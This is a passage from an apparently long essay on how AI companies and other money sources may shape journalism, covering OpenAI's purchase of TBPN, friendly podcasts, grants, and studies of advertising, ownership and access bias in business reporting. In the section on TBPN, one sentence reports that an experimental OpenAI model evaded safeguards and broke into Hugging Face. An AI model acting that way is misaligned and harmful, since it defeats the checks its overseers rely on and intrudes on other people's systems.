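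Publishers usually answer such worries by pointing to the separation between business staff and newsroom. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, said in Long Lead's *Running on AI* that he has no idea what the magazine will publish each day and that it has "a very firm rule of church and state". But Thompson also hosts a podcast, Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, whose feed links to the magazine's section for sponsored material. Altman was a guest in April 2026, according to *The Most Interesting Thing in AI* on the podcast directory CastFox. In October, Tani (2026) reported in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that the show had caused friction at the magazine. Even if the rule protects the magazine's reporters, listeners may not know whether the newsroom or the business side produced the interview.

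### What advertising did to coverage

Advertising is the closest parallel that has been measured, since an advertiser can also stop paying an outlet that annoys it. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) recorded which mutual funds five publications mentioned between 1997 and 2002, and how much each fund company had spent on advertising in each publication over the previous year. Because funds' fees and past returns are public, they could compare an advertiser's fund with similar funds from companies that hadn't advertised. They also controlled for each company's total advertising, in case heavy advertisers ran better funds.

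| Publication | Share of advertising revenue from mutual funds | Typical chance that a fund gets a positive mention | Added chance per $1 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 points |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Money | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| The Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | – | No effect found |
| The New York Times | 1.1% | – | No effect found |

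At Money magazine, the bias amounted to eight or nine places on an annual list of 100 recommended funds. Advertisers did not clearly receive fewer negative mentions, so the magazines seem to have been more willing to recommend advertisers' funds than to withhold criticism of them. The finding of no bias at The Wall Street Journal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the column studied mostly reported news and rarely recommended anything. Still, the three magazines that depended heavily on fund advertising favoured advertisers, while the two newspapers that didn't showed no sign of doing so.

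By that measure, licensing should have little effect on the largest publishers. News Corp's OpenAI deal brings in about $50 million a year, and Tobitt reports a second deal, with Meta, worth up to the same amount. News Corp takes in billions of dollars a year, so even both payments together probably leave it closer to the two newspapers than to the magazines. It is also harder to cancel a multi-year contract over one article than to pull next month's advertisements. But licensing an existing archive costs a publisher almost nothing, so the fees make up a larger share of profit than of revenue. Licensing may also affect small publishers much more.

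Gurun and Butler give a reason to worry about those. Gurun and Butler (2012), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, measured tone in more than 330,000 news stories from 2002 to 2006, using the formula

slant = −100 × (negative words / total words),

so a higher score means a more favourable story. Other things equal, local newspapers used fewer negative words about companies with headquarters nearby. When a company spent $100,000 in a month on local newspaper advertising, its slant score was about 15% more favourable. The cause could run the other way, since a company with good news may decide to advertise it. Gurun and Butler therefore predicted each company's advertising from what the rest of its industry spent, which its own good news shouldn't affect. The estimated effect of local advertising more than tripled, while the effect of advertising in national newspapers disappeared.

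They also studied the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. After it reached Pittsburgh and St. Louis in October 2003, coverage in those cities' papers depended more on how much a company advertised. So an outlet that loses one source of income may become more careful with those that remain. Many of the newsrooms now signing AI deals have been losing income for years.

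Even here, access is hard to rule out as a cause. Gurun and Butler open with two reports on a 2004 takeover by May Department Stores, a St. Louis company. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch quoted the chief executive calling it "a banner day", while The Wall Street Journal reported that the price was well above the highest analyst predictions. Gurun and Butler use the contrast to illustrate slant, but the favorable quotation came from an interview. If big local advertisers also give the local paper more interviews, access may explain part of the apparent effect of advertising.

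Car recalls are a closer comparison to AI safety than fund tips are. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) found that US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car makers that advertised with them, especially when the recall was severe. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition with online platforms for advertising increased it. The paper also found suggestive evidence that reduced coverage led to more road deaths. Because recalls are public, reporters didn't need a car maker's cooperation to cover them, so this is probably the best evidence that money can suppress safety news even when reporters don't depend on access.

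### OpenAI buys a talk show

A company can influence an outlet it owns without hinting that it might cancel an interview. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a live technology talk show hosted by two former start-up founders. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars (cited in Futrelle, 2026, *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination*). The show was about a year and a half old and drew some 70,000 viewers an episode.

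OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this. The founders also told Fortune (2026) about a clause on editorial integrity. In Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". But the show became part of OpenAI's strategy department and reports to Chris Lehane, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* describes as head of communications. OpenAI also wanted the team's help with marketing outside the show. It's hard to see how a host could freely question a product launch after helping to plan its publicity.

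The purchase also changed who paid for the show. The Next Web (2026) reported that TBPN had earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and was on course for more than $30 million in 2026, with Google's Gemini division among its sponsors. The Decoder reported that the advertising business would close. The show had taken money from one of OpenAI's main rivals, but would presumably now get nearly all its money from OpenAI. None of the magazines in Reuter and Zitzewitz's study came near that level of dependence.

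Even so, the purchase may not have changed the coverage much. Futrelle quotes Patrick Redford of the sports and culture site Defector, who said TBPN was already so devoted to cheerleading that it was "indistinguishable from marketing". If that is fair, the show was friendly before OpenAI bought it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, the TBPN host Jordi Hays saw the resulting fear as "an opportunity for commercial solutions". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was also less interested in the public alarm than in the technical details. OpenAI doesn't own his show, so ownership can't explain why he shares TBPN's outlook.

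### Chinese outlets tied to the companies they covered

A study of Chinese financial media can separate the effects of ownership from those of outlook better than a single talk show can. *Connected Social Media*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, examined articles from about 700 accounts on the messaging app WeChat between 2016 and 2023. It counted an account's operator as connected to a listed company if one held shares in the other, if the two shared a director or other key person, or if they had common ownership through a third firm. By 2023, about 15% of listed companies had such a connection.

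Jiang and colleagues scored each article's tone from −1 to 1, weighted by how closely it concerned the company. Articles from connected accounts scored 0.019 to 0.023 higher than those from unconnected accounts writing about the same company at about the same time. This gap was 30% to 36% of the average score of 0.063. They tracked the same account and company as the connection changed, so a lasting difference in outlook is an unlikely explanation.

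They then looked at 286 days on which traditional newspapers had been especially negative about a connected company. In the ten days before, connected and unconnected accounts wrote about the company in much the same tone. Afterwards the connected accounts became more favourable relative to the unconnected ones by 0.013, nearly a quarter of the average in that sample. Nothing similar happened after good news. The connected accounts mostly wrote about long-term strategy, research and partnerships rather than disputing the bad news. Hays's turn from a security breach to business opportunities looks similar, but a single remark is weak evidence.

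The effect appeared only when the bad news left room for interpretation, not when it concerned hard facts such as financial fundamentals. In AI coverage, a friendly owner would then have little influence over how an outlet reports a verified benchmark score and more over how it discusses whether safeguards are adequate. Critics of access make the same prediction about safety claims, so finding this pattern wouldn't show whether ownership or access caused it. A shared director can also pass on information, which makes the connection partly a form of access.

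Favourable coverage can be accurate. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference overall between connected accounts and traditional newspapers writing about the same companies. The connected accounts may have been too favourable, or the unconnected ones too critical.

### Shows that let executives bypass reporters

An executive can avoid reporters without owning a show. Columbia Journalism Review describes a group of podcasts that AI insiders make for other insiders. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. A guest can talk at length to a host who understands the subject and often has money in it, and the host doesn't have to ask a critic to respond. The guest's version may already have spread by the time a reporter asks a harder question.

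These shows can also discourage insiders from talking to reporters. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later the hosts of *All-In* discussed whether he was part of a coordinated campaign. One of them, David Sacks, reasonably asked what new evidence Coxon had brought, but an employee considering talking to a reporter would also have heard the speculation about a plot.

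Companies can't always bypass the press successfully. Futrelle recounts how Andreessen Horowitz courted reporters for years, turned against them after critical stories, and in 2021 launched its own publication, Future.com. Its organisers hoped founders would consider it as an alternative to The New York Times when choosing where to publish, but it closed in less than a year and a half. Friendly interviews can also lead to unwelcome coverage. When a podcast host asked Altman in October 2026 about a woman who had killed herself after talking to ChatGPT, an OpenAI publicist interrupted, and the interruption became the subject of James (2026), *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Sam Altman Question On Suicide*.

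Friendly shows could make the threat to withhold access stronger or weaker. They could strengthen it because a company that can reach the public through TBPN loses little when it drops a critical reporter. In the earlier worked example, the expected loss from a critical story doubled from 15 units to 30 when the company could reach the public directly.

But executives may also give the shows interviews that reporters used to get. Suppose they save their interesting remarks for podcasts, and a reporter's access falls in value from 10 units a year to 2. That access is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10, in total, so even a 60% risk of losing it means an expected loss of only 6. The reporter has less reason to hold back than she did at the start.

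The threat should therefore be strongest when a company has friendly outlets but still gives reporters something they badly want. OpenAI seems to be in that position. It owned TBPN when it launched Astra, yet it gave selected reporters a closed briefing and an embargoed draft. If it stopped giving reporters this kind of access, they would probably be freer to criticise the company but would know less about it.

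### Grants from AI's critics and from AI companies

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profit groups that criticised it. According to Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the story's author, but did not complain about the reporting itself. Tarbell places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months to write about AI. One of its funders is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks and was one of the groups in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

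Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the centre keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting rather than answer its findings. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell as saying it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Semafor that the outlets' own editors supervise the fellows.

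Even if all of this is true, it doesn't refute OpenAI's point. A firewall stops a funder from changing a sentence, but not from influencing how many reporters cover AI risk. Another backer, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, with ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. So a fellow's critical story about OpenAI might please a campaign group and, less directly, a competitor. Coefficient Giving said it is not involved in coverage decisions. Semafor also noted that fellows had published scoops critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and some stories favourable to AI, which one would not expect from a simple campaign against OpenAI.

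NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start. But OpenAI's complaint doesn't show that anything in the story was wrong, and the company had an obvious interest in changing the subject. Semafor also had a conflict to report, because it had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow, whose work it never published. A specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give Semafor's reporter an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

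OpenAI's own giving to journalism raises the same question. In July 2026 it promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports non-profit local newsrooms. Axios reported that the first round had led to direct grants for 31 organisations. OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content told Axios that the local news partnerships were part of OpenAI's mission. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two journalism schools, and listed earlier support, including a 2023 grant to help start a journalism ethics initiative at New York University.

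Tarbell's grants are tied more directly to coverage, because they pay people to report on AI. OpenAI's mostly pay for tools, engineers and training, but they reach far more newsrooms and may benefit an editor who later has to decide whether to give a reporter a week to work on a story about OpenAI. Nobody seems to have compared the work of Tarbell fellows with that of colleagues in the same newsrooms, or coverage in newsrooms with and without OpenAI's support. Until someone does, it would be inconsistent to treat one kind of grant as corrupting and the other as harmless.

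### Expertise and time

A reporter can favour a company without having a conflict of interest. If she can't interpret a system card, or has only forty minutes to read it, she will rely on the company's summary, which the company will have written to make a good impression.

The Astra launch supports this explanation. Outlets with no visible stake in OpenAI mixed up scores from different harnesses, while a reporter who had attended the closed briefing did not. Reporting the scores correctly required some knowledge of the benchmark but no source inside the company. Fortune published its comparison of archived announcements the next day, when there had been time to do it.

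Reuter and Zitzewitz's results support the same conclusion. The funds that advertisers displaced from the magazines' lists would have earned readers about the same returns as the funds that replaced them. The larger problem was that the magazines' positive recommendations didn't predict returns, with or without the bias. Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have done better by picking the funds with the lowest fees. Independence from advertisers was not enough to make Consumer Reports' recommendations useful. It takes no advertising, but the US share funds it recommended trailed similar funds by 0.13 percentage points a month. That gap was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for risk.

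Gurun and Butler found less support for this explanation. They reasoned that overstretched reporters would rely most on press releases when a company was hard to understand, so complex companies should get friendlier coverage. Instead, companies with easier-to-read financial filings got slightly friendlier coverage, and the number of businesses a company ran made no clear difference in their main test. But these tests measured how complex the companies were and did not measure how many reporters a newspaper had or what they knew. Hu (2024), in *Financial News Production*, tested newsroom resources more directly by comparing how different outlets covered the same company as the outlets' advertising income changed. Hu found that these changes affected both the quantity and the quality of financial news. A newsroom's budget can evidently affect its coverage even when no advertiser wants anything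 in return.

There is little direct evidence for the AI beat, and no study appears to link the size of an outlet's AI team, its deadlines or its reporters' technical training to the number of errors it makes. Semafor reported that newsrooms under financial strain found it hard to resist the young reporters whose pay the Tarbell fellowships covered, which suggests that resources are short. OpenAI offers training too, but the uses it describes are mostly ways to work with AI, such as analysing public records and translating stories. Learning them would not necessarily teach a reporter what to ask about a misconfigured safety test.

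A shortage of expertise may also be part of why access is powerful, which makes it harder to call access a minor cause. A reporter who can't interpret a test herself depends on whoever explains it to her first, usually the company on launch day, while one who can needs executives mainly for their reactions.

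## What studies of executives and business reporters measured

Merger coverage is unusually well suited to measuring how closeness to executives affects reporting. Rival newspapers write about the same announcement within a day or two, and some of their reporters know the bidding company far better than others do. Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists’ Social Networks*, used such stories to test two predictions. If Dyck and Zingales were right that reporters give companies favorable coverage in exchange for information, reporters with ties to the bidder should write softer stories. If contact with executives mainly informs reporters, those with ties should write stories that are more informative than their rivals' but no more slanted.

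### Two newspapers on the same deal

Xu collected takeover bids involving listed US companies from 1997 to 2016, along with the first article that The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times each published after the official announcement. Both newspapers covered 651 of the bids, which gave Xu 1,302 articles to compare.

An archive doesn't record friendships, so Xu used three indirect measures of a reporter's ties to a bidder. A reporter had a working tie if she had written at least two stories solely about the bidder in the previous twelve months. She had a school tie if she had attended the same university as its chief executive, and a social media tie if the two followed each other on Twitter. Xu's examples of working ties include Betsy McKay, who covered PepsiCo's purchase of Quaker Oats in December 2000. She had written more than ten stories about PepsiCo that year, several of which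 featured interviews with its top executives. But Xu inferred closeness from the number of stories and did not record which reporters had interviews or briefings.

Xu measured tone by the share of negative words, using a dictionary made for financial writing. Common entries include "loss", "failure" and "doubtful". Simply comparing connected reporters with unconnected ones would be misleading, because editors might send the connected ones to cover better deals. Xu therefore compared the two articles on each deal. In simplified form, the comparison is

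N(WSJ) − N(FT) = c + b × [T(WSJ) − T(FT)] + other differences between the reporters,

where N is the percentage of negative words, T is 1 if the reporter has a tie and 0 if she doesn't, and c is the usual difference in style between the newspapers. The price of the deal and its chances of success are the same for both articles, so they cancel out. The effect of a tie, b, comes from deals where one reporter had a tie and the other didn't. Xu also allowed for each reporter's sex, experience, knowledge of the industry and distance from the bidder's headquarters.

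Working ties were associated with a drop of 0.514 percentage points in the share of negative words (b = −0.514). Negative words made up about 1.4% of an average article, so this was a relative drop of about 37%, or roughly seven negative words instead of eleven in an 800-word story.

| Type of tie | Share of articles | Drop in negative words, same deal | Drop after allowing for the reporter's usual tone | Drop measured against the bidder's press release |
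|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 27% | 37% | 40% | 22% |
| School | 2% | 20% | 34% | 24% |
| Social media | 0.8% | 59% | 52% | 47% |

The fourth column, which converts Xu's estimates to percentages in the same way, makes it unlikely that connected reporters are just positive writers in general. The figures for working ties are much more reliable than the rest, because school ties appear in only about 26 of the 1,302 articles and social media ties in about ten. The 20% figure for school ties also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With so few articles, the 59% figure for social media ties doesn't show that following an executive on Twitter matters more than covering a company for years. Xu also warns against drawing strong conclusions from either of the rarer ties.

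For scale, Xu notes that Gurun and Butler linked a similar change in tone to $200,000 a month of advertising in a national newspaper. This comparison is weak, because the effect of national advertising disappeared when Gurun and Butler tried to isolate its cause.

A working tie may also reflect knowledge. A reporter who has written about PepsiCo ten times may see less to worry about in a takeover than a newcomer does, and she may be right. Xu found no clear link between tone and either experience or specialising in the industry, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though a reporter can know the soft drinks business well without knowing PepsiCo. The definition is also so broad that Fried's two Axios stories about GPT-6 Astra would count as a working tie.

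Mergers leave a lot of room for opinion, so Xu also studied 378 articles about companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of accounting fraud. About 5% of the words in these articles were negative, and working ties lowered that share by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a sixth. Connected reporters evidently wrote more gently even when the news was plainly bad, although this test compared stories about the same company rather than about a single announcement.

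### When the connected reporter leaves

Ties and soft coverage could have a common cause. For example, a company that is hard for outsiders to understand may try harder to befriend reporters, and may also get gentler coverage for other reasons. Xu therefore used reporters' promotions, which can break a tie without changing the merger being covered. If a company's only connected reporter leaves for a more senior job at another outlet a few months before a merger, someone else has to cover it. The timing of her promotion is unlikely to depend on the merger. Xu excluded reporters who had been demoted or had quit journalism, since biased work might have caused their departure.

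Connected reporters' coverage was also softer in this test. The estimated drop in the share of negative words was 0.19 or 0.32 percentage points, depending on whether Xu allowed for differences between reporters. That is about 14% or 23% of the average share, well below the 37% in the main comparison. The smaller estimate is only about a third of the main one, though Xu describes both as close to it. With just ten departures, the test gives modest evidence that ties soften coverage but a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

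A departing reporter also takes her knowledge of the company with her. Her replacement may write a harsher story because he owes the company no favors, or because he understands it less well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a case in which a reporter stayed on the beat after the company stopped giving her interviews, as happened with Hao and OpenAI.

### Whether the softer stories were less accurate

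Xu took vague language as one sign of inaccuracy. Reporters with working ties quoted the bidder's chief executive about 15% more often than other reporters covering the same deal. They used slightly fewer numbers, about 11% more words expressing uncertainty and about 10% more weak words such as "might". Xu read this as a way to obscure what the deal was like. That is possible, but nobody knows on the day a merger is announced whether it will succeed, so "might" is often accurate. Franzen's warning that Astra's score might not be comparable with those of other models would also have counted as vague.

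Share prices are a better test because they can be compared with what happened later. On the day a connected reporter's story appeared in the Journal and the day after, the bidder's shares did about 1.6 percentage points better than those of bidders covered by unconnected reporters, after adjusting for market movements and differences between the deals. Over the next eight weeks or so of trading, they did about 2.5 points worse. Over the whole period there was no reliable difference. If connected reporters had learned good news about these deals, the early gain should have lasted.

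The early gain was larger for front-page stories. It was smaller for companies that many analysts followed or that had a high share of institutional investors, who are presumably harder to mislead. These patterns fit the idea that soft stories briefly made some investors too optimistic. But the test compared different deals, so unlike the comparison of tone, it did not cancel out differences between them. For example, companies that reporters often write about may also attract investors who overreact to any news. Xu also found more rival bids after connected stories but did not claim that the stories caused them.

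Counting negative words would also miss errors such as the mismatched benchmark scores in the Astra coverage. Xu's tone results show that connected reporters wrote differently about the same events, but the argument that they misled readers depends mainly on the share prices.

### Where the reporters went next

Xu also followed the careers of 555 reporters. Those with ties to a company were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to leave for a job outside journalism, and about 17 points more likely to move into an industry they had been connected to. Xu mentions that reporters who had covered a technology company commonly moved into public relations at one.

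The reporters may have left journalism because soft coverage damaged their reputations, or because their contacts brought them job offers. Xu did not try to separate these explanations. Companies may also hire people they already know, in which case the move is weak evidence about the earlier stories.

If reporters do hope for such jobs, some coverage that looks gentle in exchange for access may have nothing to do with access. A reporter who would like to work in the industry has a reason to be gentle even if its press offices never return her calls. Restricting briefings would not remove that incentive, although newsroom rules on job negotiations might reduce it.

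### Flattery, retaliation and shunning

Xu's newspaper archive doesn't include the conversations behind the stories. *Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011) used a large survey to study how chief executives and journalists dealt with each other. Chief executives were more likely to ingratiate themselves with journalists after their companies had reported low earnings, and those journalists tended to report more favourably on the company. Ingratiation may therefore affect coverage most when a company has bad news to explain.

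They also found that chief executives retaliated against journalists who wrote relatively negative reports, limiting or cutting off communication with them. This deterred other journalists from writing negative reports about the same company later. This finding is the most direct evidence that punishing one reporter makes others more cautious, and it gives some support to the worry about Tesla's public attack on Edward Niedermeyer.

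A reporter who writes a critical story can also lose sources at companies the story didn't cover. In *Persona Non Grata?*, Shani and Westphal (2016) studied how chief executives treated journalists who had criticised one of their peers. These executives were especially likely to keep their distance if they were friends of the criticised executive, resembled him demographically, or identified with him as a fellow member of the corporate elite. Shani and Westphal found that this distancing strongly influenced how positive or negative the journalists' later reporting was, across all the companies they covered. The effect depended on whether a journalist was early or late in her career.

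Shunning can double the expected loss in the earlier worked example, where a 30% chance of losing access worth 50 units meant an expected loss of 15. Suppose the reporter also has access worth 50 units at each of three other companies, and the story creates a 10% chance of losing each. That adds 3 × 0.1 × 50, or 15, for a total expected loss of 30. She might then drop a story that she would have published if only one company could punish her.

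Executives may shun critical reporters less in the AI industry, where some companies compete fiercely. An executive at Anthropic has little obvious reason to avoid a reporter who has just embarrassed OpenAI, and may welcome her call. If so, a reporter who covers several AI companies should find it easier to criticise one of them. But a story that embarrasses the whole industry would give all of its executives a reason to avoid the reporter.

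### Executives who vouch for each other

Reporters covering a company often ask executives at other companies for their opinions. Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012) found in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press* that such opinions may be favours. They surveyed chief executives and journalists about large and mid-sized US companies from 1999 to 2007. When a company reported disappointing earnings, chief executives elsewhere sometimes told reporters that its leader had a good strategy or that industry conditions were to blame.

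In one case, a food processing company announced weak earnings in April 1997. Its chief executive learned that the head of a large food retailer had praised his strategy to a reporter and blamed the industry for the result. When the retailer was in trouble a little more than a year later, the food processor's chief executive told a reporter that the retailer's problem was labour and raw material costs, not leadership. Executives also returned favours indirectly. The head of a construction company defended a different executive from the one who had helped him, explaining, "Someone had recently helped me in that situation, so I should help him." Others spoke up for people known for defending their peers.

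In all three of Westphal and colleagues' detailed examples, a reporter was among the people who told executives about the supportive comments. The reporters may have been making conversation or hoping for a reply, but they helped the executives keep track of who owed whom a favour.

Westphal and colleagues expected praise from another executive to influence coverage more than a chief executive's praise of himself, because it looks less self-interested, and their results supported this. The results also suggested that some of the apparent success of companies' own efforts after bad earnings was due to help from other executives. Reporters prefer to quote executives from the same industry because they know the business, but these executives are also the most likely to owe each other favors. A reporter covering an AI launch could have the same problem with praise from a business customer that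 received the model early.

These three studies have consistent results but aren't fully independent. James Westphal worked on all of them, and at least two relied on surveys of executives and journalists. Surveys can cover private conversations that Xu could not see, but respondents may forget a favour or describe their own motives too favourably.

Media companies can also have ties to other companies through their executives and directors. Hossain and Javakhadze (2020), whose work Xu contrasts with his own topic, studied company directors who also worked in media and found that these directors improved coverage of takeovers before the deals were announced. Ru and colleagues (2020) studied connections between media and company executives in China. Findings about executives or directors may not apply to reporters, who depend on companies for interviews in a way that a media company's director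 does not. Jiang and colleagues' Chinese study of shared ownership and directors has the same limitation.

### When access makes reporting more informative

Defenders of access can point to *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015), a dissertation that tested whether articles contained information about companies' future earnings. Li began with 296,497 Wall Street Journal articles published between July 1995 and June 2012, removed those with no named author or with missing data, and analysed the remaining 132,107, which were written by 1,404 journalists.

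Besides counting negative words, Li measured how much each article differed from the ten most recent Journal articles about the same company:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the ten earlier articles.

Similarity ranges from 0, when two articles share none of the words counted, to 1, when they use all the same ones. Li then tested whether more novel articles came before larger earnings surprises, good or bad. If they did, the reporters had probably found information missing from the company's past results and analysts' forecasts.

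Li found that the articles did contain information about future earnings, especially when the journalist was experienced or had been a columnist. This is fairly surprising, because only about 7% of the journalists whose education Li could trace had studied economics or business. To look for an explanation, Li examined the quotations in the articles, excluding those from public statements and conference calls. About 14% of the articles quoted someone from the company directly. Among experienced journalists, these articles contained more information about future earnings than articles without such quotations. So did articles that quoted fund managers or outside experts. Quotations from analysts added no information once Li controlled for analysts' own forecasts.

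That supports Levy's claim that talking to people inside a company turns up things an outsider would miss. But experienced journalists' articles no longer reliably predicted earnings surprises when the journalists were very close to one company. Li found this in two groups, both made up of journalists who had written more than ten articles about the company. Those in one group had also covered it for at least two years, and those in the other got more than half of their first-hand information from its management. In one test, the remaining association was only 0.006, and a result at least that large would occur 69% of the time if there were no association.

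Li concludes that access helps only if journalists stay independent. A less damaging explanation is that the companies a reporter covers in more than ten articles are mostly prominent, and many analysts and rival reporters also watch them closely. Even an entirely independent reporter would find it hard to learn something new about their earnings. Li allowed for company size and several other differences but, unlike Xu, didn't compare two reporters covering the same event. A reporter may also write dozens of articles about a company because it keeps making news, without being close to anyone there.

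Still, Xu and Li reached compatible findings by different methods. Reporters who wrote repeatedly about a company were gentler with it and were not detectably better at predicting its results. Both studies used the Journal, covered many of the same years and treated repeated coverage as a sign of closeness, so their weaknesses partly overlap. The most plausible reading is that a reporter benefits from a few good conversations with management but not from relying on management for most of her information.

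Access also affects whether reporters write about a company at all. Boustanifar and Mansouri, in *Management Disclosure and Media Coverage*, used machine learning to score how often managers avoided questions during calls with investors. Companies received less media attention after evasive calls, particularly from professional outlets that produce original reporting. Reporters apparently had less information to report. Evasion might therefore protect a company from scrutiny without the company threatening a particular reporter, although companies could also become evasive when they have little interesting to say.

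### What reporters say about losing access

In April 2018, Andrew Call and three other business professors began surveying financial journalists about how they work. They emailed 4,590 journalists, of whom 462 replied, and interviewed 18. Their paper, *Meet the press*, reports that journalists routinely use private phone calls with management and often face negative consequences when they portray a company unfavourably.

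LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work* summarises the figures from the paper's 2018 draft. When developing an article about a company, 75% of the journalists were very likely to deal with its media relations staff, 63% to use private contacts with its management, and 49% to use its annual or quarterly filings. After a negative article, 53% thought it very likely that they would hear from media relations, and 22% that they would lose access to management.

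The 22% is the share of journalists who considered losing access very likely, not the share of critical stories that led to a loss of access, so it can't replace the invented 30% in the worked example. Some of the other 78% may have thought losing access fairly likely, and others may rarely write anything a company would want to punish. A call from a press officer may be a complaint, a correction or an attempt to repair the relationship rather than a punishment.

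Roush (2018), in *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate*, reported that journalists felt "substantial" pressure to stay on cordial terms with companies. But the survey also found strong reasons to resist that pressure. According to LeCompte, 83% called holding companies accountable a very important personal motive, and 94% said accuracy was very important in how their employers judged them. Exclusive content was very important to 79%, which can either add to the pressure or counter it, because a reporter can get exclusives from a friendly executive or by publishing what an executive wanted to hide.

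Only about 10% of the journalists who received the survey answered it. LeCompte suggests that the most scrupulous journalists may have been more willing to reply. Those who had recently lost access may also have been more likely to reply. More than 70% of respondents worked for eight large outlets, including the Journal, the Financial Times and Reuters. A company may be more hesitant to exclude a newspaper that its investors read than to exclude a small website.

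The survey is good evidence that many journalists rely on management and expect some retaliation, but it can't show whether they changed a story as a result. Westphal and Deephouse's findings on deterrence come closer to showing this. A journalist who says accountability matters to her may still leave out an awkward paragraph without thinking of it as a favour.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

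None of these studies covers AI companies. Most of the evidence is also at least ten years old, from a time when executives had fewer ways to bypass reporters.

A specialist AI reporter probably has closer ties to the companies she covers than most reporters in these studies had to theirs. In Li's sample, journalists who wrote about a company in a given year averaged fewer than two articles about it that year. A reporter on the AI beat may write that many about OpenAI in a week, and would soon pass both Xu's threshold for a working tie and Li's for low independence. If repeated coverage softens tone, most specialist AI reporting should be affected. But the effect would be hard to measure, because nearly every reporter who knows the subject would have a tie, leaving few equally knowledgeable reporters without one for comparison.

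AI coverage also lacks a check that share prices provided in Xu's study, where professional investors with money at stake apparently corrected excessive optimism about a merger within weeks. No market sets a price on whether a model's safeguards work, and private companies don't have a public share price at all.

Researchers could still adapt Xu's method to model launches. A launch produces many stories about a single event, and researchers can often find out who attended the briefing. They could compare briefed reporters with others of similar experience, counting factual errors, missing test conditions and omitted weaknesses instead of negative words. They would have to wait before scoring the stories, because corrections like the one to Astra's health results can take weeks.

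## Whether access explains the missed warnings before 2008

Studies of tone compare stories that reporters wrote, so they can't show which stories nobody pursued. Those are easier to find in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, because courts, regulators and journalists later established much of what had gone wrong.

The trouble began with subprime mortgages, which are high-cost loans to people with weak credit. By the mid-2000s, staff at some of the largest lenders were forging documents, inventing incomes and hiding fees to sell them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Boiler Room* (2008) opens with a borrower who told his mortgage broker that he could not read or write, but whose loan application credited him with 16 years of education. Wall Street banks financed the lenders, bought the loans, bundled them into bonds and sold the bonds to investors, often with high credit ratings. They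 also repackaged many of the bonds into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which were even harder to understand. A lender that could quickly sell a loan had little reason to care whether the borrower could repay it. A Morgan Stanley executive recalled that his bank "almost couldn't produce enough" bonds to satisfy investors.

### Starkman's 730 stories

After the crash, Dean Starkman investigated whether the business press had warned the public. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Power Problem* (2009), he and two colleagues examined nine outlets. These were Bloomberg News, three magazines (Business Week, Forbes and Fortune) and five newspapers (the Financial Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times). They covered January 2000 to June 2007. By then two hedge funds at the investment bank Bear Stearns had collapsed, and it was too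 late for warnings. They searched a news database for the names of lenders and banks alongside terms such as "predatory lending", and asked the outlets to send in their best work, which the Post declined to do. Starkman, who had worked at the Journal from 1996 to 2004, admitted that nothing he wrote there deserved a place on the resulting list.

The list had 730 entries when the article came out. Starkman compared this with the 220,000 stories that the Journal alone published in the same period, but the comparison is less damning than it looks because most of those stories had nothing to do with mortgages. The 730 entries came from nine outlets over 90 months, which is slightly less than one story per outlet per month. Even that rate overstates how often the outlets published warnings, because Starkman included some background items and admiring profiles for contrast.

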